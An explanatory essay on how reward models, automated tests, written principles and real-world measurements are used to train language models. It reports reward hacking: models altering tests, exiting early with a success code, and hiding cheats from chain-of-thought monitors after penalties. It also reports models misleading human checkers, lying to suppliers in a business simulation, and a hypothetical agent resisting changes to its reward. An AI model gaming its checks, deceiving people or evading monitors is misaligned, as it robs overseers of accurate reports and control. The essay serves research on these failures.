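The method is attractive because people can recognize many things they can't define. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons of short video clips, although nobody had written a formula for a good one. OpenAI applied the method to its InstructGPT models in 2022. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent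 of the time, so even a model that perfectly predicted one contractor's choices would often have been wrong about another's.

### Training against the scores

Developers then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximizes

$$\text{average } r \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

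Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained model, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the probabilities of answers have moved from those of $\pi_0$. Under this rule, the best policy's probability for each answer is the starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose two answers are equally likely at first and A scores 1 higher than B. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives answer A 73 per cent of the time, exactly as often as people choose it. With $\beta = 0.5$ it gives A 88 per cent of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it almost never gives B. Training with a small $\beta$ therefore exaggerates a mild preference, and it would do the same if A scored higher only because of an error in the reward model.

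Developers call it over-optimisation when a reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judges would have been too slow and expensive for so many measurements, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised answers against the small models, and checked the results with the large one.

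The simplest way to optimize is to have the model write $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. This moves the model a distance $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ from where it started, where $D_{\text{KL}} = \ln n - (n-1)/n$. Gao and colleagues found that true quality, as judged by the large model, followed the curve

$$d\,(a - b\,d)$$

in which $a$ reflects how fast quality improves at first and $b$ how fast the errors catch up. For reinforcement learning, the curve was $d\,(a - b \ln d)$. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, choosing among more answers would have these effects:

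| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

Larger reward models and those trained on more comparisons gave better results. The penalty for moving away from the starting model worked much like stopping early, in that it did not lead to better answers at any given distance. These curves come from models that are small by today's standards. The stand-in for human judgement was also a reward model, so the experiments did not measure any fault it shared with the smaller reward models.

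The problem has since appeared in the training of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company used preference scores to make R1 more helpful, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. Its 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1* reports that longer training with these scores led to reward hacking, in which the preference score kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

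Over-optimisation can also mislead people directly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check each answer from a language model, before and after the model was trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After the model's training, people approved wrong answers more often, by 24 per cent on reading questions and 18 per cent on programming ones, though the model had not improved at either task. Flattery is another example, since users also tend to reward it.

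More accurate reward models should help, and there is room for improvement. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2, a test from 2025, than on the easier test it replaced. But accuracy isn't all that matters. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, also from 2025, Noam Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a language model very slowly, if it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the language model is likely to write. A less accurate reward model with larger gaps between scores can produce a better language model in the same time. Singh and colleagues similarly found in their experiments with boxes that the most faithful reward is not always the best one for a learner with limited time.

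### Tests instead of opinions

For most of R1's training, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models. Instead, a program compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with a key, or ran its code on test cases. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An experimental version was trained only with such checks and a rule requiring it to lay out its reasoning in a fixed format. Its score on problems from a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent.

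Explicit tests became central to training because they don't need people to judge each attempt. A program can check millions of attempts with little computation, and its ten-millionth check is as reliable as its first. The model can also find solutions that no human demonstrator would have written, because the answer key contains only the final answer.

DeepSeek's method has the model attempt each problem several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, so success counts for more when it is rare. Here is how that works for eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing:

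| Attempts that pass | Average reward | Weight on each success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 2.65 |
| 0 | 0 | No successes to strengthen |

This is a sensible way to learn from a lucky breakthrough, but it works badly when the task is faulty. If the task is impossible and a single attempt passes by editing the tests, that attempt gets the largest weight in the table.

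A model's scores can rise without the model learning from the content of the tests. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a model from the Chinese Qwen family with rewards assigned at random. Its score on a set of mathematics problems rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Qwen had probably already learned useful habits, such as working through problems in code, that almost any further training would bring out. Experiments on a single family of models can therefore make a reward look better than it is.

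### What the tests let through

Tests cover only some of what a program might do. A program that gives the wrong result for one input in ten will still pass 20 randomly chosen tests 12 per cent of the time ($0.9^{20}$). A model that sees the tests can pass much more often by writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected results. It can also change the tests or interfere with the program that runs them. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described two such tricks in 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. A model in training learned to end the program before the tests could run, with an exit code that signalled success, and to have the tests skipped.

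The measured rate of cheating varies enormously with the task:

- In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one collection of tasks and about 30 per cent on another. On one task in the second collection it cheated every time. METR suggested that the agents cheated more on the second collection because they could see how it was scored.
- *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, altered tests to contradict the written instructions, so that any pass was a cheat. On one set of software tasks, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. On another set, a strict instruction to stop and report faulty tests cut its rate from over 85 per cent to about 1 per cent.
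- *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini each cheated on more than half of a set of invented tasks where this meant causing serious harm and evading oversight.

These rates come from tasks that tempt a model to cheat, and sometimes leave it no other way to pass, so they are weak evidence of how often a model cheats in ordinary use. *Your AIs don't do what you want* collects more than 3,000 cases from real work, ranging from small nuisances to losses of thousands of dollars. The cases show that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many tasks went well.

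The fall to 1 per cent in *ImpossibleBench* is encouraging because it shows that the model could follow the user's wishes when the user spelled them out. But users would have to foresee every cheat to rely on this. OpenAI's researchers have also seen models reason more about how they are being graded or watched, whether or not they are in training. OpenAI calls this metagaming. It does no harm by itself, but a model needs it to get round a safeguard.

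Even when a model passes tests without cheating, its code can fall short. In another study from 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real software tasks. The code passed the project's own tests 38 per cent of the time, but none of it was ready for the project to use. It often lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own, or was hard to read. Training a model only to pass the tests would not reward it for fixing these problems.

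A fixed score can omit more serious things than documentation. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the start-up Andon Labs, a model runs a vending-machine business and is scored on its final bank balance. According to a Russian news report, *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon came third. It invented confirmation emails, lied to suppliers, and decided not to refund a customer for a faulty product because a refund would lower its final balance. Andon Labs was testing the model, but a company that used the same balance as a reward in training would be rewarding the lies.

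The economist Daron Acemoglu blames measures like these for much of the recent misbehaviour of AI agents. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), an article in The Korea Times, he argues that training on approval, engagement, task completion and benchmark scores makes models prone to cheating and overconfidence. He recommends simpler measures and models built for narrow uses. Narrow uses would make it easier to check what a measure leaves out. But programming tasks with automatic tests are already narrow and their measure is already very simple, so it is doubtful that simpler measures would solve the problem.

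### A penalty in the wrong place

Models often write openly about a cheat in their reasoning before they answer. In Baker and colleagues' study, a monitor that read the reasoning caught 95 per cent of the instances of the two tricks described above, compared with 60 per cent for a monitor that saw only the model's actions. When the researchers penalized the model for plans to cheat that the monitor found, the model cheated less at first, but with enough training it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

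Google later made a similar mistake by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to explain why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty meant for taking shortcuts also fell on the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

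| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to cheating in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions that tend to go with cheating | Rose by 26% |
| Share of cheats that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who looked only at the first row would have thought the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats at about the same rate.

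Such a penalty can train a model to cheat without mentioning it. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task pass 20 per cent of the time and cheats always pass. Passing adds 1 to the reward, and mentioning a cheat subtracts 1. An honest attempt then earns 0.2 on average, an open cheat earns 0 and a silent cheat earns 1. Honest attempts earn more than open cheating, as the developer hoped, but silent cheating earns the most.

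The fall of 61 per cent probably overstates how much the model stopped acknowledging its cheats. If cheats increased in line with the features in the second row, 100 cheats at the start would have become 126. Silent ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, and acknowledged ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the drop in vocabulary would then have come from the model discussing its cheats more briefly, or no longer discussing cheats it didn't carry out. Even so, silent cheating would have risen about fourfold, which would be serious.

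Other companies have exposed models' reasoning to a grader by mistake, with less obvious effects. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of written reasoning to the reward function, and went unnoticed long enough to affect three Claude models. (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning.) OpenAI examined its own errors in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* and found no clear loss in how well monitors could use its models' reasoning. It could not rule out subtler effects, and still expects that enough training pressure on the reasoning would make it less useful to monitors.

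*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, from researchers at Google DeepMind, offers an explanation for the difference. The outcome depends on whether the model can earn the reward while still writing out the reasoning it needs. In one experiment, a model had to track a series of coin flips while a penalty pushed it to write less, and it began using abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence. A penalty that doesn't conflict with the necessary reasoning should do little harm. In Google's accidental run, the penalty conflicted directly with the reward, because the tests still rewarded shortcuts while the penalty discouraged the model from discussing them.

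Google now tries to avoid training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to the policy quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 4 Argon*. It does use what the monitors find to repair faulty training tasks. Repairing a task takes longer than adding a penalty, but it removes both the reward for cheating and the incentive to hide it.

### Principles written in words

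A test needs a result that a program can check, and a reward model needs thousands of choices between responses. A written principle can cover a new kind of situation in one sentence. But gradient descent needs a number, so developers have to turn that sentence into a score or an example for the model to imitate.

*Constitutional AI* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how to train a language model using a written list of principles. The model answers a difficult request, criticizes its answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that better fits a principle, and these choices are used to train a reward model, as human choices would be. This replaces many of the human judges, but the language model still trains against a learned reward model,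 which it can over-optimize.

Anthropic's first list for Claude consisted of short instructions. The constitution it published in January 2026 is a long document written mainly for Claude, and it gives reasons for most of its guidance. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training. Claude helps write training material based on it, including conversations where the constitution is relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers.

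*Deliberative Alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a different procedure. A model sees a request along with the relevant rules, and reasons about how they apply. A judge that also has the rules selects the best examples. Developers then train the model on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it has to recall them. During reinforcement learning, the judge scores further answers, but developers hide the model's reasoning from it for the same reason that Google gives.

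OpenAI publishes what it wants from its models in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means more than literal obedience. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a person comparing job offers, where the model may consider that the person once mentioned wanting predictable hours, provided it makes this assumption visible and lets the person correct it. OpenAI retired most of its detailed rules on style because users differ in what they like.

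Mowshowitz doubts some of this in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He contrasts the five values, which he describes as rules of action, with Claude's constitution, which puts more weight on character. He objects that OpenAI treated passages about loving humanity and being curious as matters of style, and that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give no guidance in hard cases. The last objection matters most for training, because if every reading of a principle leads to the same answer in the examples, a model can learn the answer without learning the principle, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run right.

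### Whether models learn the reasons

A model that has learned a rule and one that has learned the reason for it usually behave alike, but they behave differently when the rule no longer serves its purpose. Suppose a model learns to tell anyone who mentions chest pain to see a doctor, because the pain may be a sign of a heart attack. If a cardiologist asks about a patient's chest pain, a model that has learned only the rule will tell the cardiologist to see a doctor.

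Some evidence suggests that models can work from general principles. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with little more than the principle of doing what is best for humanity. The largest models became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, although no rule mentioned power. Longer lists of principles still gave better control over particular harms.

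In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to reason about and follow a short set of principles against deceiving people or acting covertly. On 26 kinds of test unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert action fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, so the effect of training extended far beyond avoiding one forbidden act. But the trained model also remarked more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness accounted for some of the improvement.

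Other results are less favourable. Khursheed and colleagues, for example, found that giving reasons for the rules made little difference. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI accepts that its current models do not fully reflect the new Model Spec and is looking for training methods to help them learn its principles.

The stage at which a model is trained on the principles may matter. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* traces most of the safety-related behaviour of Gemini models to two early stages, training on large amounts of text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning contributed much less. If this holds for other models, the examples that developers write from their principles could shape a model's values more than the scores they assign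 later. However, this is an informal result about one family of models, and the cheating experiments at Anthropic show that reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour a great deal when the rewards are bad enough.

Written principles also conflict with one another. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), by Jifan Zhang and colleagues, tested 12 leading models on generated requests that set one value against another, such as fairness against a company's profits, and found more than 70,000 cases where the models' answers differed substantially. Where OpenAI's models disagreed with one another, they were much more likely to have broken the company's Model Spec. The AI judges often disagreed about whether an answer complied, so a clearly worded principle can still leave a grader a lot of room for interpretation.

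### Rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go programs, and Richard Sutton, known for the reward hypothesis, argue that an agent rewarded by people's opinions of its plans can't discover ideas that those people fail to appreciate. They want agents to learn over months or years from the measured consequences of their actions. A health assistant could earn rewards based on a user's heart rate, sleep and activity, and a science agent could earn them based on the measured strength of a new material.

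No single measurement covers everything a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network combine several measurements into a reward. The user's expressions of satisfaction would slowly change how the network combined them. User satisfaction would then have the same role as the fitness function in Singh and colleagues' outer search, while the agent learned from the combined measurements. A little human feedback could therefore direct a large amount of learning. Silver and Sutton suggest this would also make the agent safer, because people who saw it pursuing a badly chosen goal could change the reward before it did much damage.

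Steven Byrnes replied the same month that the plan leaves the central problem unsolved. An agent rewarded for a user's satisfaction can do well by helping the user, but also by deceiving them or pressuring them to say they are satisfied. Adjusting the reward works only as long as the agent allows it. A capable agent whose goals came from its current reward function would foresee that a worried user is about to change that function, and would have a reason to hide the problem or prevent the change. Byrnes thinks people mostly avoid treating each other this way because they have inborn social drives, such as compassion and a wish for others' approval, and nobody yet knows how to write a reward function with the same effect.

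Byrnes's objection is hard to answer for an agent that plans far ahead and understands how its reward works. It applies less to a weak health assistant whose settings the user can change at any time. Slow harms would still be a problem. If an exercise plan improved a user's heart rate this month but wore out their knees in ten years, neither the measurements nor the user's satisfaction would reveal the damage in time to prevent it.

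### How the methods compare

| Method | What it can cover | Main cost | How a model can game it | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | Anything that people can compare | Many human or AI judgements | Answers that look better than they are | Developers can query it, but cannot read its reasons |
| Explicit test | Results that a program can check | Writing sound tests and running them | Special cases, altered tests | Anyone who has the code |
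| Written principles | Most things that words can describe | Careful drafting, and a model to judge each answer | Answers that suit the judge's reading of the words | Anyone can read published principles, but not the private graders |
| Measurements adjusted by users | What sensors record and users notice | Sensors, and long waits for results | Altered readings, influence over the user | Users can see the measurements, but perhaps not how the network combines them |

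An explicit test is easier to repair than a learned reward model. A developer who finds that a model has edited the tests can block its access to them, which stops that cheat. If a reward model overrates confident answers, the developer has to collect new comparisons and retrain it, which may shift the error somewhere else. The earlier result that a proxy is almost never completely safe to optimize applies to both, but faults in a reward model are more worrying because they are spread over billions of weights and are harder to find and fix.

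For tasks that have no answer key, developers have tried to get some of the clarity of explicit tests by writing a separate list of criteria for each question. In OpenAI's HealthBench, a test from 2025, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, about ten for each, and a model checks whether an answer meets them. An answer that merely sounds confident is much less likely to meet a criterion such as advising the user to call an ambulance than to be chosen as the better of two answers. But the doctors had to think about each conversation separately, and their lists can miss a requirement as easily as a program's tests can.

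Anyone can read the Model Spec or Claude's constitution and object to a passage, as Mowshowitz did, but the reward models, test suites and instructions to AI judges are mostly private. These produce the scores used to update a model's weights. When a model behaves badly, a reader of the published principles can tell that it broke them, but usually can't tell whether the grader rewarded it for doing so.
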